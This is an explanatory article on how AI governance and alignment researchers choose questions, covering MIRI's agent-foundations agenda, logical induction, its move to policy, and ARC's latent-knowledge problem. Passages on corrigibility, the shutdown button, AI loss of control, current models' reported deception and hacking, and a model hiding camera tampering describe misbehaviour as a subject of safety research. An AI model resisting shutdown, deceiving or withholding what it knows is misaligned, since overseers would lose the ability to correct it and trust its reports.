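# Strategy Research in AI Governance and Conceptual Research Agendas in AI Safety

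## Strategy research, conceptual research and how each chooses its questions

Strategy research in AI governance is the study of what people who want advanced AI to go well should try to achieve. AI governance covers the laws, policies, norms and institutions, inside companies as well as governments, that shape how people build and use AI. Much of AI safety, the neighbouring technical field, concerns alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Researchers in both fields pay special attention to transformative AI, which would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. When they began, no such system existed to study, and they had to decide which questions about it to take up first.

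Researchers have chosen their questions in two main ways. Some start from a choice that a funder, a company or a government faces and ask what the people choosing would need to know. Others start from a problem they consider fundamental and work through it whether or not anyone is waiting for the answer. Groups that take the second approach often publish a research agenda, which lists the problems they commit to work through and gives reasons for them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, published an agenda of mathematical problems. The funder Open Philanthropy took the first approach when it produced a forecast of transformative AI, known as biological anchors, to help plan its own grants.

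### From high-level goals to working policy

In 2022 Sam Clarke, a researcher in AI governance, sorted the field's work along a spectrum from foundational to applied. Strategy research is at the foundational end and aims to identify which high-level goals are worth pursuing. Tactics research comes next and looks for plans to achieve a chosen goal. One of Clarke's examples is the Windfall Clause, a proposal for sharing the benefits of advanced AI that is meant to weaken developers' incentive to race one another. Policy development turns a plan into a request that an official could act on, down to the exact wording, because a subtle loophole can make a regulation useless. Advocates then work out who should make the request, to whom, and when. Finally, civil servants or company staff implement the policy.

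The order is not strict. Advocates learn things in meetings that require a proposal to be redrafted, and researchers do better if they know early what is politically feasible.

Strategy research can address fairly narrow questions. For example, Clarke counted the question of how a language model's performance changes with its size as strategy research, because the answer bears on when transformative AI might arrive. If it will arrive soon, slowly building up a large field of experts looks less promising.

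Clarke also distinguished between targeted and exploratory strategy research. Targeted research addresses a question because the answer would help with a larger question that someone has already identified. Clarke's example is estimating how much computation the human brain performs. The estimate helps to forecast transformative AI, and the forecast affects which goals to pursue. Exploratory research begins before anyone has identified a specific larger question. A researcher might study China's industrial policy, for example, expecting it to help with several important questions without knowing which.

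The difference matters for a project's theory of impact, which is the series of steps by which its backers expect it to change what happens. One can write down these steps for the brain estimate and look for the weakest. The middle steps are missing for the study of industrial policy, so its funders are betting on the researcher's judgement.

*A summary of current work in AI governance* (2023) adopted Clarke's spectrum and cautioned anyone judging the results of strategy work that much of it remains unpublished. The public record probably understates how much people have done.

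### The case for strategy before tactics

Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson had argued three years before Clarke that strategy research deserved priority over other kinds. They were writing for Convergence Analysis, a new organisation that planned to do strategy research, so they had an interest in the conclusion. Their subject was existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a comparable and permanent loss, with AI as one source among several. They defined strategy research as "high-level research on how to best achieve a high-level goal" and placed it between values research, which is about what to aim for, and tactics research. Finding out what the world is like and improving research methods support the work at all three levels.

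The case for strategy research starts from uncertainty about what to do. People who wanted to reduce existential risk agreed roughly on the goal and did not expect further reflection to overturn it, but they lacked strategic clarity, which in AI governance means justified agreement about which intermediate goals would improve the outcome of advanced AI. They could not tell which actions would help, which would make no difference and which would do harm. They had a lot to learn, and learning by acting is risky. An advocate who approaches the wrong policymakers, or the right ones badly, can make governments less likely to take the subject seriously. A strategy paper is several steps removed from action, which leaves time to catch mistakes. People who skip the research still act on a model of what works, but an unexamined one, such as the idea that when something seems important one should try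 to persuade influential people of it.

Rozendal and colleagues thought strategy research should eventually give way to research at the level below. They pictured the value of each level of research as an s-curve. Progress is slow at first, because the questions are tangled and the level above is still unsettled. It speeds up as good results raise new questions worth asking, then slows once researchers have solved the big questions or found them intractable. By then, research at the level below is more valuable. They suggested, as a rule of thumb, working at the highest level where new information still makes a large difference. They offered the curve as a model and did not test it against the history of other fields.

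They acknowledged that some circumstances would weaken the case for strategy research. It takes time to produce results, so someone who expects human-level AI soon may do better to act on a best guess. It also needs an audience able and willing to use it. If enough good strategic advice already exists and few people act on it, the money should go to lobbying. Other people's irreversible moves, such as a premature national AI policy, may also force a response before the analysis is ready.

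In the comments, a reader called Max accepted much of the framework but doubted the payoff. Max suspected that this type of research had already found nearly all the major considerations it could reliably find. Max proposed a test in which Convergence could refute this suspicion by delivering valuable strategy research within a few years. Convergence welcomed the test but replied that foundational work may need time to produce results. That is fair, but it also makes the test hard to fail, because Convergence could attribute a lack of results to needing more time.

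### Conceptual research and the fixed agenda

Conceptual research clarifies ideas or builds theory through argument and mathematics, with little or no experiment. Writers define its limits differently. Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" work, they check whether a clear metric improved. In normal science, they check whether a hypothesis fits the data or whether the mathematics is correct. Conceptual research covers the rest, where neither experiment nor formal proof can settle much and people have to judge the work by thinking about it. Philosophy and futurism are central examples. Carlsmith's later essay, *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, notes that philosophy is a narrower domain than conceptual research.

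Carlsmith counts mathematics as normal science. The wider definition of conceptual research, which includes mathematics, is more useful for describing alignment theory, where a proof can be easy to check but its relevance to any real AI system is still open to argument.

adamShimi (2021), in *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research*, drew a line close to the wider definition. Conceptual alignment research clears up confusions about such matters as deception and power-seeking in AI systems, and looks for approaches to the problems that this brings to light. Applied alignment research tests those ideas by experiment and adapts existing machine learning to them. Experimenters who care about future systems often have to use a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that stands in for a later safety problem. Whether a given proxy is a good one is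 itself largely a conceptual question.

Conceptual work is also part of ordinary science. A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* described looking up how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters, its chemical messengers, and finding very different numbers. The commenter attributed the discrepancy to a false assumption behind one of the measurements, where a strict empiricist might conclude that measurements vary with context and method. Collecting more numbers would not be enough to find the assumption, because it was unstated.

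A group has several reasons to choose its problems in advance. If a theory takes ten years to build but the need for it will become obvious only two years before the deadline, someone has to start before the need is obvious. The work is also cumulative, so a partial result is of little use if everyone has left the problem by the following year. An agenda can also protect researchers from fashion. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, John Wentworth (2024) uses two imaginary newcomers to explain how such fashions arise. Alice spends a few months on a hard problem, correctly sees that she has made no progress, and moves to another subject. Bob picks something easier, gets tangible results, and keeps his motivation and funding. If this happens across a field, most of the people left in it are working on easy problems, whether or not those problems matter.

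adamShimi had earlier described the institutional side of the same pressure. Machine learning conferences almost never published conceptual alignment research, while applied work drew on skills that universities teach, and by 2021 it had far outgrown its counterpart in people, publications and prestige.

Committing to a list of problems gives Alice a reason to stay with them but does not help her solve them, which is why Wentworth's own remedy was to recruit people with roughly the ability of a physics postdoc. Wentworth also concedes that the story leaves open whether the easy problems are the wrong ones. One later reviewer of the essay argued that much of what it criticises is correct prioritisation by tractability. Another admired the diagnosis but thought that researchers with well-developed taste can do excellent work by following their curiosity, without aiming at "the problem".

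Fixed agendas also risk running out of time. In the discussion under adamShimi's post, Rob Bensinger of MIRI explained that the institute had diversified mainly because it came to think it might not have time to finish its core theoretical work.

### What an answer is worth

People who start from a decision can formally rank questions by the value of information, which is how much better they can expect the decision to turn out if they answer a question first. Health economists use this method routinely. Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, explain it for public health models, such as one that predicts how many strokes a cut in traffic pollution would prevent. They distinguish the expected value of perfect information, the gain from removing all uncertainty, from the expected value of sample information, the gain from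 one particular study with its limited data. No study can be worth more than perfect information, and a study is worth doing if its own expected value exceeds its cost.

In a hypothetical example, a funder thinks transformative AI has a 40% chance of arriving early and must choose between two programmes. The payoffs are in arbitrary units of benefit.

| | Early (40%) | Late (60%) | Expected payoff |
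|---|---|---|---|
| Programme A | 100 | 20 | 52 |
| Programme B | 30 | 60 | 48 |
| Choosing after learning the answer | 100 | 60 | 76 |

Without further research, the funder picks A, because its expected value is 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 20 = 52 and B's is 48. A funder who knew which case was true before choosing would pick A in the early case and B in the late one, for an expected value of 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 60 = 76. The information is therefore worth up to 76 − 52 = 24.

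Real studies fall short of that. Suppose a study is right 80% of the time, whichever answer is true, and the funder follows it. Correctly predicting early arrival has a probability of 0.32 and yields 100, while correctly predicting late arrival has a probability of 0.48 and yields 60. Predicting late arrival when it is early has a probability of 0.08 and yields 30, and the opposite error has a probability of 0.12 and yields 20. The expected value is 65.6, so the study is worth 13.6, a little over half the ceiling.

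A and B are equally good when the chance of early arrival is 4 in 11, or about 36%. The funder's estimate of 40% is just above that. A careful study that could only move the estimate to 38% or 42% would leave the funder choosing A either way, so it has no value for this decision, however much it teaches people about AI. It might still be quite valuable to someone facing a different choice.

Researchers also start at the end on a larger scale when they work backward, choosing present questions by asking what a desired end state would require. *Framing AI strategy* (Stein-Perlman, 2023) describes two versions. In one, the researcher lists the actors who matter, works out what it would be good for them to do, and asks how to bring that about. In the other, the researcher imagines a future in which AI has gone well, looks for the conditions that made it go well, and treats those conditions as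 goals.

### Missing options and missing concepts

Computing the value of information requires a list of options. Jackson and colleagues assume that a decision-maker chooses from a finite set of policies and can express every uncertainty as a probability distribution. In a young field, the list of options is often the weakest part of the analysis.

If the invented example also includes a programme C, which nobody had thought of and which yields 70 no matter when AI arrives, the funder should choose C and gains 18 over A without learning anything about dates. A fully informed funder would choose A in the early case and C in the late one, for an expected 82, so perfect information is now worth 12 instead of 24. The original calculation overvalued the forecast because it left out C.

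Stein-Perlman uses the word "affordances" for actions that an actor would gladly take but would not think of unaided. To look for them, he listed kinds of actions open to states, such as funding research or nationalising a company, and to AI companies, such as merging with a rival or allowing an outside audit. Such lists may prompt ideas, though by definition they leave out any really new action.

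The other gap is a lack of concepts. Rozendal and colleagues give the example of hearing about an improved method of writing genes. Someone with no strategic understanding wouldn't know what to do with this fact. They would need a framework that connects it to particular risks and responses. Stein-Perlman's example from AI is the alignment tax, the extra cost of building an aligned system compared with an unaligned one. The goal "make AI systems aligned" is too vague to guide much research. With the concept of a tax, researchers can instead ask how to lower the cost and how to raise the amount that developers would pay, until that amount exceeds the cost. They can study each question and attach estimates to it, which they could hardly do with the original goal.

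A practical funder could accept this justification of conceptual research, but almost any project can claim it. If two research teams each propose to develop a concept nobody has invented yet, the funder has very little to compare except the teams' past work.

### The subject and the rule for choosing it

A study's subject does not show how researchers chose it, because both governance and technical researchers can start from a decision or from a fundamental problem. The brain's computing power is a neuroscience question, but Clarke's hypothetical researcher studies it because a choice of goals depends on it. An interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of AI models, can choose its next project by asking what a safety check will need within the year. Governance scholars can pursue a set list of questions about international institutions through several changes of government,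 without any official asking for the results.

The way researchers choose their questions, unlike the subject they study, determines when to stop. Researchers who choose questions to inform a decision can stop once the funder or government has made it, or once no plausible finding would change it. Researchers who follow an agenda stop when they solve the problem or lose confidence in the agenda, and they have to judge for themselves whether a year of poor progress is a reason to quit.

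## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute: from mathematical theory to governance

For about a decade, MIRI's agent foundations researchers worked on mathematical problems that no company or government had asked about. MIRI's governance staff now study decisions they expect governments to face.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and two co-founders set up the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000, under another name, to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. They assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this was wrong, and around 2003 the organisation turned to alignment. From about 2006 to 2012 it mostly built communities of people concerned with existential risk. In 2013 it took its present name and began full-time technical research on agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideal agent would model the world,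 reason and choose its actions.

### Working backward from a safe superintelligence

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) set out the agenda. Its aim was a system smarter than any human that reliably pursues beneficial goals, and whose builders have good reason to be confident that it will. The builders would need to know how to make an agent that pursues the goals they give it, how to specify good goals, and how to keep the agent open to correction, since early versions would contain mistakes.

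Soares and Fallenstein did not think testing alone could justify confidence in a superintelligent system. They cited a 2002 experiment in which a search program, given the task of designing an oscillating circuit, turned tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. Tests on a simulated board would have missed this unless the programmers had thought to simulate radio. A superintelligent system would find many more such solutions, so its builders would also need a formal account of why it should behave well.

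MIRI chose research problems by asking which parts of the task it still could not solve if the task were made much easier. Its main example was a computer the size of Jupiter whose only goal is to make as much diamond as possible. Unlimited computing power is enough, in principle, for many tasks in AI. For example, a program that receives scores from a sealed box can try every hypothesis about the box, keep those that fit, and take the actions they predict will score highest, without ever looking inside a hypothesis. The diamond-maker has to look inside, because it must find the carbon atoms in its own model of the world, count the diamond in each predicted future, and keep counting correctly after it learns that atoms have smaller parts. Nobody knew how to write that program for a computer of any size, and MIRI took this as a sign that a concept was missing that faster machines would not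 provide.

MIRI's model for this kind of progress was Claude Shannon's work on chess, and it wanted to do the same for general intelligence. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the one before. In 1950 Shannon described how a computer could play perfectly by searching the tree of all possible games. No computer can finish that search, and Deep Blue, which beat the world champion nearly half a century later, did not search the whole tree. But its programmers still needed the ideas of game trees and backtracking.

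The agenda then dropped any problem that mathematicians could not start on immediately, that other researchers would probably solve anyway, or that people could safely leave to an AI. For example, proving that software is correct was essential to safety, but the agenda left it out because a large community already worked on it. Soares and Fallenstein also wanted tools that would help specifically with aligned systems, because more general tools might help people build powerful AI before anyone knew how to make it safe.

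All this depends on the theory arriving in time for the practical system, as it did in chess. Soares and Fallenstein conceded that in many fields application came first, but argued that some theory has to come first where mistakes can kill people. That is a good reason for developers to wait, but they may not do so.

### The problems on the list

MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) lists six supporting papers, one for each problem area. The work on realistic world-models addresses a flaw in the standard theories, which treat an agent as something outside its environment that exchanges signals with it. A real AI system is part of the physical world it is trying to understand, so researchers need to say which worlds such an agent should consider possible and how to judge whether it is doing well in them.

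Decision theory is harder than it looks because an agent should compare what would happen under each available action and choose the best, but a deterministic program will only ever take one of them. Soares and Fallenstein used the prisoner's dilemma as an example, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other although both do better if both cooperate. Suppose a program plays against an exact copy of itself. Under standard causal reasoning, the program treats the copy's move as fixed and betrays it. But the copy will make the same move, so the program would do better to cooperate. A full theory would also have to cover an opponent that makes the same choice only 98% of the time.

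Vingean reflection, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, concerns agents that design successors smarter than themselves. An agent cannot predict everything its successor will do, or the successor would not be smarter, so it has to trust the successor on general grounds. The natural argument is that the successor reasons as the agent does, that the agent's reasoning is sound, and that the successor's reasoning must therefore be sound too. Results related to Gödel's incompleteness theorems show that a formal system that accepts this argument becomes inconsistent.

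Corrigibility means that an agent does not resist correction. A simplified version of the problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button but has no incentive to cause or prevent the press. Penalising deception is not enough, since a clever agent would look for behaviour just outside the definition of deception. Value learning is the study of how a system could learn what people care about, given that nobody can write it all down. In 2016, MIRI announced a result in the remaining area, logical uncertainty, as a major breakthrough.

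### Logical induction

Someone can know exactly which program a computer is running and still not have had time to work out what it will output. Probability theory does not allow for this kind of uncertainty. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then every true statement implies that it is, including 1 + 1 = 2. A reasoner who follows the rules must therefore be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, even without calculating it.

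*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) proposed a different standard, described in terms of a stock market. A slow theorem-prover runs in the background, and by day n it has proved a finite set of sentences, Dₙ, which only grows. On day n, the reasoner publishes a price Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1 for a share in each sentence φ. The share pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, so the price serves as the reasoner's probability for φ.

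A trader is a rule that turns each day's prices into orders to buy and sell, whose sizes vary continuously with the prices. Each assignment of true and false that is still consistent with Dₙ gives a possible value for the trader's holdings on day n. The trader exploits the market if, over time, these possible values have a fixed lower limit but no upper limit, so that it risks a limited amount and can win without limit. A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices no efficient trader can exploit. "Efficient" means that a computer can work out the orders for day n in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

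This weakens an old test of rational belief, which requires that no bookmaker can get a person to accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. A bookmaker can do this to anyone who is unaware of even one logical fact, so only a reasoner who knows all of logic can pass. Garrabrant and colleagues limited the bookmaker to efficient strategies and required only that its winnings not be unlimited.

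They proved that a computable logical inductor exists for any such theorem-prover. In outline, their algorithm combines the efficient traders into one firm and gives each a limited budget, with smaller shares for those further down the list. Each day it finds prices at which the firm's orders can gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true. Such prices exist because the orders vary continuously with the prices. If any single trader could win without limit, the firm could too, which these prices prevent.

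Many properties follow from this one criterion. Suppose the price of a sentence kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents forever. A trader could buy one share at each low and sell it at the next high, gaining at least 20 cents each time and never risking more than 40. Its winnings would have no limit, which the criterion forbids, so every price in a logical inductor must eventually settle.

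Similar reasoning applies to claims that nobody has checked yet. If two claims cannot both be true, a trader who sells a share in each collects both prices and owes at most $1, so the sum of the prices cannot stay much above $1. If nobody can efficiently predict distant digits of π, about one in ten claims of the form "the nth digit is a 7" will be true. A trader who could keep buying them at 5 cents would gain 5 cents a share on average, and this buying pushes the prices up towards 10 cents.

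Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, listed twelve requirements for good reasoning without logical omniscience, many of them from earlier philosophers and logicians. They had designed logical inductors to meet only two, computability and resistance to exploitation. The other ten followed from the definition, including consistency in the limit and greater trust in future beliefs than in present ones. This is good evidence that the definition is a natural one and was not just pieced together to fit the list.

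It is also very far from a usable program. The algorithm wastes computing resources and has no way of choosing which questions to spend them on. Its guarantees hold only eventually, with poor bounds on how long that takes, so the probability it gives for a question someone cares about today may be nonsense. Its developers called it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They had something like Shannon's description of perfect chess for one part of reasoning, but had not yet turned it into a practical method.

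### Outside reviews and a growing budget

People outside MIRI found its research hard to judge. In 2016 Open Philanthropy carried out an unusually thorough review. It asked MIRI for its best results of the previous 18 months, and MIRI sent five. Four technical advisers, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, shared the reviewing with eight outside academics. Logical induction was among the five, but MIRI had not yet written it up, and only Christiano and a programme officer, Daniel Dewey, reviewed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda.

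Most of the reviewers thought the work was technically nontrivial but unimpressive, with the clear exception of one paper on a proof system that can reason about itself. The advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce without supervision in one to three years. They generally did not think solving the agenda's problems would be crucial to reducing the risks of advanced AI. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the training of large neural networks.

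MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress, because they would have too little time to discuss the work. If that was right, their reaction was only weak evidence about progress. But the same prediction makes it hard for any short review to count against MIRI. The advisers' point about deep learning is harder to dismiss, because it concerned how useful the solutions would be even if MIRI found them.

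Open Philanthropy had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years but gave $500,000. It was unsure of its own assessment, and noted that the most optimistic of its advisers tended to be Christiano, who had thought about these questions longest and later began his own theoretical programme. It also credited MIRI with describing the alignment problem in detail when few others were interested, and saw value in having researchers who approached the subject so differently. A funder that starts from its own decisions can reasonably support a fixed agenda on such grounds, as a small bet in an area where it thinks its judgement is most likely to be wrong.

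In October 2017 Open Philanthropy increased its support, committing $3.75 million over three years. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) explains that an outstanding machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of logical induction. Open Philanthropy's advisers were still sceptical on balance, but it was now more confident that MIRI's research had a real chance of being extremely valuable. It gave a further $2.65 million, as its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) records, and then $7.7 million in 2020. Its four grants to MIRI came to about $14.6 million. MIRI (2020) expected Open Philanthropy's money to cover roughly 60% of its budget for 2020 and 2021.

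The review of logical induction raised the funder's opinion of MIRI's research in 2017, but the 2019 and 2020 grants do not show that this opinion rose any further. For both, the funder described the pros and cons as much the same as before, and a committee set the amounts by pooling its members' judgements. The grants were for general support, and by then MIRI was spending much of its effort on work other than agent foundations.

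### The programme that "largely failed"

MIRI had begun to diversify in the summer before the first grant. It said in *New paper* (2016) that it would divide its research time about equally between agent foundations and a new agenda on aligning advanced machine learning systems. In 2017 it started a more engineering-heavy programme, which became its main focus. MIRI's leaders hoped to find new foundations for building powerful AI, ones that could replace gradient descent (the repeated small adjustments by which developers train neural networks) and produce systems whose thinking people could follow.

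Few people outside MIRI learned what the programme involved. The *2018 Update* (2018) defended MIRI's decision to keep results private by default, citing its leaders' fear that publishing could speed up the development of dangerous AI. It also appealed for software engineers to join.

In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Nate Soares, by then the executive director, wrote that the programme had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He did not know whether MIRI had carried it out badly, the field was too hard, or the underlying theory was flawed. He added that MIRI was moving too slowly given how close artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking, might be.

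This was not a verdict on agent foundations, though readers have sometimes taken it as one. In the same update, MIRI named two pieces of foundational theory as its most interesting public work of the year. Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames let a theorist draw the boundary between an agent and its environment in different ways. Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism is a theory of reasoning for cases where the truth may not be among the hypotheses a reasoner can consider. When one reader described MIRI as giving up on its approach to agent foundations, a staff member replied that it was scaling back only the 2017 programme.

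So little of that programme is public that outsiders cannot tell which of Soares's three explanations is right, and another group could repeat the failure without knowing it. Abram Demski, one of the agent foundations researchers, later wrote that secrecy had probably slowed MIRI's research significantly by cutting off feedback, though he acknowledged that some of his colleagues disagreed.

### The turn to governments

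MIRI spent the next two years looking for a better plan. In January 2024 Malo Bourgon, its new chief executive, announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. Through its policy work, MIRI sought an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood far better how to make it safe. If governments were not ready for that, MIRI wanted them at least to build the legal and technical means to stop later.

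MIRI's view had changed because its leaders had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and because they were surprised by how seriously people took the danger. They had lost hope partly because OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were better than some of them had expected. Yudkowsky's article calling for a worldwide moratorium was the most visited page on *Time* magazine's website for a week. The heads of three leading AI companies signed a statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. At a forum in the US Senate, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened by asking the guests for their probability of doom. Bourgon still thought such policy efforts were very unlikely to succeed, but he chose them because every other plan he knew of looked worse.

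MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023 on when AGI would arrive. The median answer was nine years, or about 2032. The mean was 14.6 years, partly because one person answered 52.

Lisa Thiergart, who worked at MIRI, recorded her disagreement in the announcement. She accepted that a short-term push on policy could help but thought that research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium and long term. She wanted MIRI to do technical work that regulators could use, such as developing safety standards and scientifically sound measures of risk, and to draw on agent foundations where that helped. She expected more from persuading AI companies and building agreement among scientists than from major regulation within one to three years. She had a practical point, because a government that decides to restrict dangerous AI still has to define which systems it means, and it can't get that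 definition from general arguments about extinction.

In June 2024 MIRI announced that the Agent Foundations team would leave at the end of the month. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had originally sponsored the team, had become increasingly pessimistic that its work would produce significant results in time. MIRI's leaders had considered changing the team's focus or keeping it as an independent group with its own restricted funding, but decided against both.

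### Whether the theory failed or ran out of time

This history is better evidence that the programme was slow than that the theory was wrong. Nobody at MIRI said that the theorems were false or that the questions had turned out not to matter. After the team left, people inside and outside MIRI told Demski to continue roughly the same work. A MIRI employee later described the team as a clear success for its time and said its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. These people were sympathetic to the programme, but their views show that some who knew the work well still believed in it.

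The shortage of time does not explain everything, because whether a programme is too slow also depends on how long it needs. Bourgon conceded in the announcement that the whole field, including MIRI, had made little progress compared with what was required. After leaving, Demski worked mainly on the question of when one intelligence can trust another that it cannot predict in detail, which is close to the Vingean reflection problem on the 2014 list. Logical uncertainty had a partial solution, but much of the rest of the list was still open after a decade.

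The theory might also have been sound but of little use for the systems that companies were building. In 2016 Open Philanthropy's advisers had said they expected it to help least if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning. The median forecast in MIRI's own poll fell well within that period, and by then the leading systems all used deep learning. So as MIRI's forecasts shortened, its critics' objection applied with more force. More time would have helped only if someone had found a way to apply the theory to neural networks.

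Soares and Fallenstein had expected solutions to these problems to be useful whether smarter-than-human AI was ten years away or a hundred. They may well have been right, but this did not address how long the solutions would take to find. Without even a rough estimate of that, MIRI had no agreed point at which to decide that the agenda was behind schedule.

Another objection is that a halt, even if MIRI achieved one, would be worth little unless people used the time to learn how to build safe AI. One reader of the January 2024 announcement predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and would discourage people from technical work. Soares and Yudkowsky's partial answer was that people at their present level of ability should not attempt alignment at all, and should use the time to enhance human intelligence and let smarter people solve it. But someone would then have to research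 enhancement, which was not among MIRI's three priorities either.

How much this matters depends on how long a halt would last. If it were indefinite, people could build up a field after it began. But if it lasted ten years and the field needed five to recover its expertise, half the time would be gone before serious work started. Team members continued the research independently, and MIRI still supported a small amount of alignment research in late 2025, but the theorists had lost an employer that could keep them working on one hard problem for years. Demski, for example, spent much of the first half of 2024 on the decision that ended his job and then on grant applications, and he asked the public for donations.

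### Four scenarios for advanced AI

In May 2025, MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a new agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, with about 400 research questions arranged around four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. The team noted which questions suited people inside government or AI companies, which were too vague to be projects, and which would have to wait. It marked about 40% of the projects as especially important.

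In the team's preferred scenario, Off Switch and Halt, countries build the legal and technical means to stop dangerous AI work anywhere in the world, and later use them to impose a moratorium that could last decades. In the US National Project, the American government races to build superintelligence and uses it to control AI development everywhere else. Light-Touch is close to the world of 2025, with private companies in the lead and little government intervention. In Threat of Sabotage, progress stays slow because each rival power is ready to disrupt any project it finds alarming.

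The team rated each scenario on four dangers. Two of them are loss of control, where AI systems disempower humanity, and harmful lock-in, where bad values or institutions, such as a global dictatorship, become permanent.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
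| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Many of the questions concern what would make a scenario work. For a halt, researchers would need to find out how governments could monitor the computing hardware they know about, and what else they could control besides hardware and security. For a national project, researchers would need to find out how to measure the American lead and how the project's leaders could recognise that their strategy had become too dangerous. Threat of Sabotage requires security at AI projects to be strong enough to keep powerful models away from terrorists but weak enough for rival states to see what is happening and interfere.

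By the end of 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares had published a bestselling book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and MIRI's governance team had helped write an annotated draft treaty, followed by a draft international agreement. For 2026, MIRI projected spending of about $8 million, including $3.2 million for outreach and $2.3 million for research, which included most of its governance work. The governance team planned to write detailed proposals that politicians could use directly, including the exact legislation needed to verify how people use AI chips. The communications staff expected to produce less new material and to help others who were warning about the dangers of AI.

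Most of what is known about this work's effect comes from MIRI. It reported that members of Congress had told it the book influenced their thinking, that Bourgon had testified to a Canadian House of Commons committee, and that one of its researchers had addressed a United Nations scientific advisory board. These are signs of access, and MIRI said it remained to be seen how much would lead to action. When a potential donor asked for a list of past projects with their costs and results, an employee replied that MIRI mainly wanted supporters who would back a range of unusual bets without a full justification for each. MIRI now works on policy, but it still asks funders to trust its judgement, much as it did when it worked on theory.

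### Research by people who already favour a halt

The governance team called the other three strategies "reckless and dangerous" and said that it did not endorse them. A reader may still wonder how much its research can help someone who has not yet decided which strategy to support.

If no finding would persuade the team to stop favoring a halt, answers to its questions won't help it choose among the four scenarios. They can still help it bring about a halt, which would make much of the agenda tactics research in Clarke's terms. Some of the questions are useful whichever scenario one prefers. For example, a government would want to know how to protect secret algorithms whether it was racing to build superintelligence or trying to enforce a moratorium.

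The table of ratings is less useful to an undecided reader. The team said it based the ratings mainly on its general descriptions of the scenarios, and the Off Switch and Halt scenario describes a halt that works. The ratings for the national project reflect several ways it could go wrong, while the difficulty of achieving a halt appears in a separate list of drawbacks. Someone deciding what to attempt needs to know the risks of attempting a halt, including one that a major power refuses to join or that other countries try to enforce by sabotage or war.

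The team also works for an organisation with a firm position. MIRI described the purpose of its governance work in 2025 as finding out how to halt the development of superintelligence and engaging with the people who could do it. A researcher there who came to favour a national project would be arguing against the purpose of the job. Clara Collier, reviewing the book, complained that the technology had changed but MIRI's conclusions had not. In 2008 Yudkowsky was writing about hand-coded systems, while modern ones learn from large amounts of human writing. A MIRI employee replied that the type of system had never been central to the argument, because any sufficiently powerful AI would be hard to make safe and one that nobody understood would be harder still. That position is coherent, but few discoveries about neural networks could count against it. The employee also said that MIRI had predicted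 the deception and hacking by current models, which is better evidence because the models might have behaved otherwise.

Some answers to the team's questions could weaken the case for a halt. The team asked how much computing power frontier AI will need, and whether controlling access to it is a workable way to govern AI. Monitoring large data centres is useful only while dangerous systems require them. If the computing power they need fell far enough, a small hidden project could break a moratorium, and the plan would need much more intrusive surveillance or another means of control. The team would then have to publish a result that damaged its preferred policy. Funders who want independent advice could ask the team beforehand what result would change its mind, and could pay supporters of the other scenarios to answer the same questions.

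## The Alignment Research Center: a theoretical programme with stated odds

Paul Christiano, one of the advisers who reviewed MIRI's research for Open Philanthropy in 2016, led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He then founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit with its own theoretical agenda. Like MIRI's agent foundations team, ARC works on mathematics that no company or government has requested. But ARC studies the kind of neural network that companies already train, and Christiano has given numerical odds that the agenda will succeed, so others can see what his case for it depends on.

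### From hidden knowledge to explanations

ARC's first report, in 2021, set out the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. An AI system may build an internal model of the world that contains facts its outputs leave out. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, gives the example of a system trained to predict camera footage in order to prevent bank robberies. If a burglar tampers with the camera, the system may predict footage that looks normal, even though its internal model includes the tampering. The bank wants the system to report the tampering.

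The bank could train the system to answer questions by rewarding correct answers in cases where people know the truth. But in those cases, a system that reports what is really happening gives the same answers as one that reports what a person watching the footage would believe, so the training rewards both equally. Their answers differ only when someone has faked what the camera shows.

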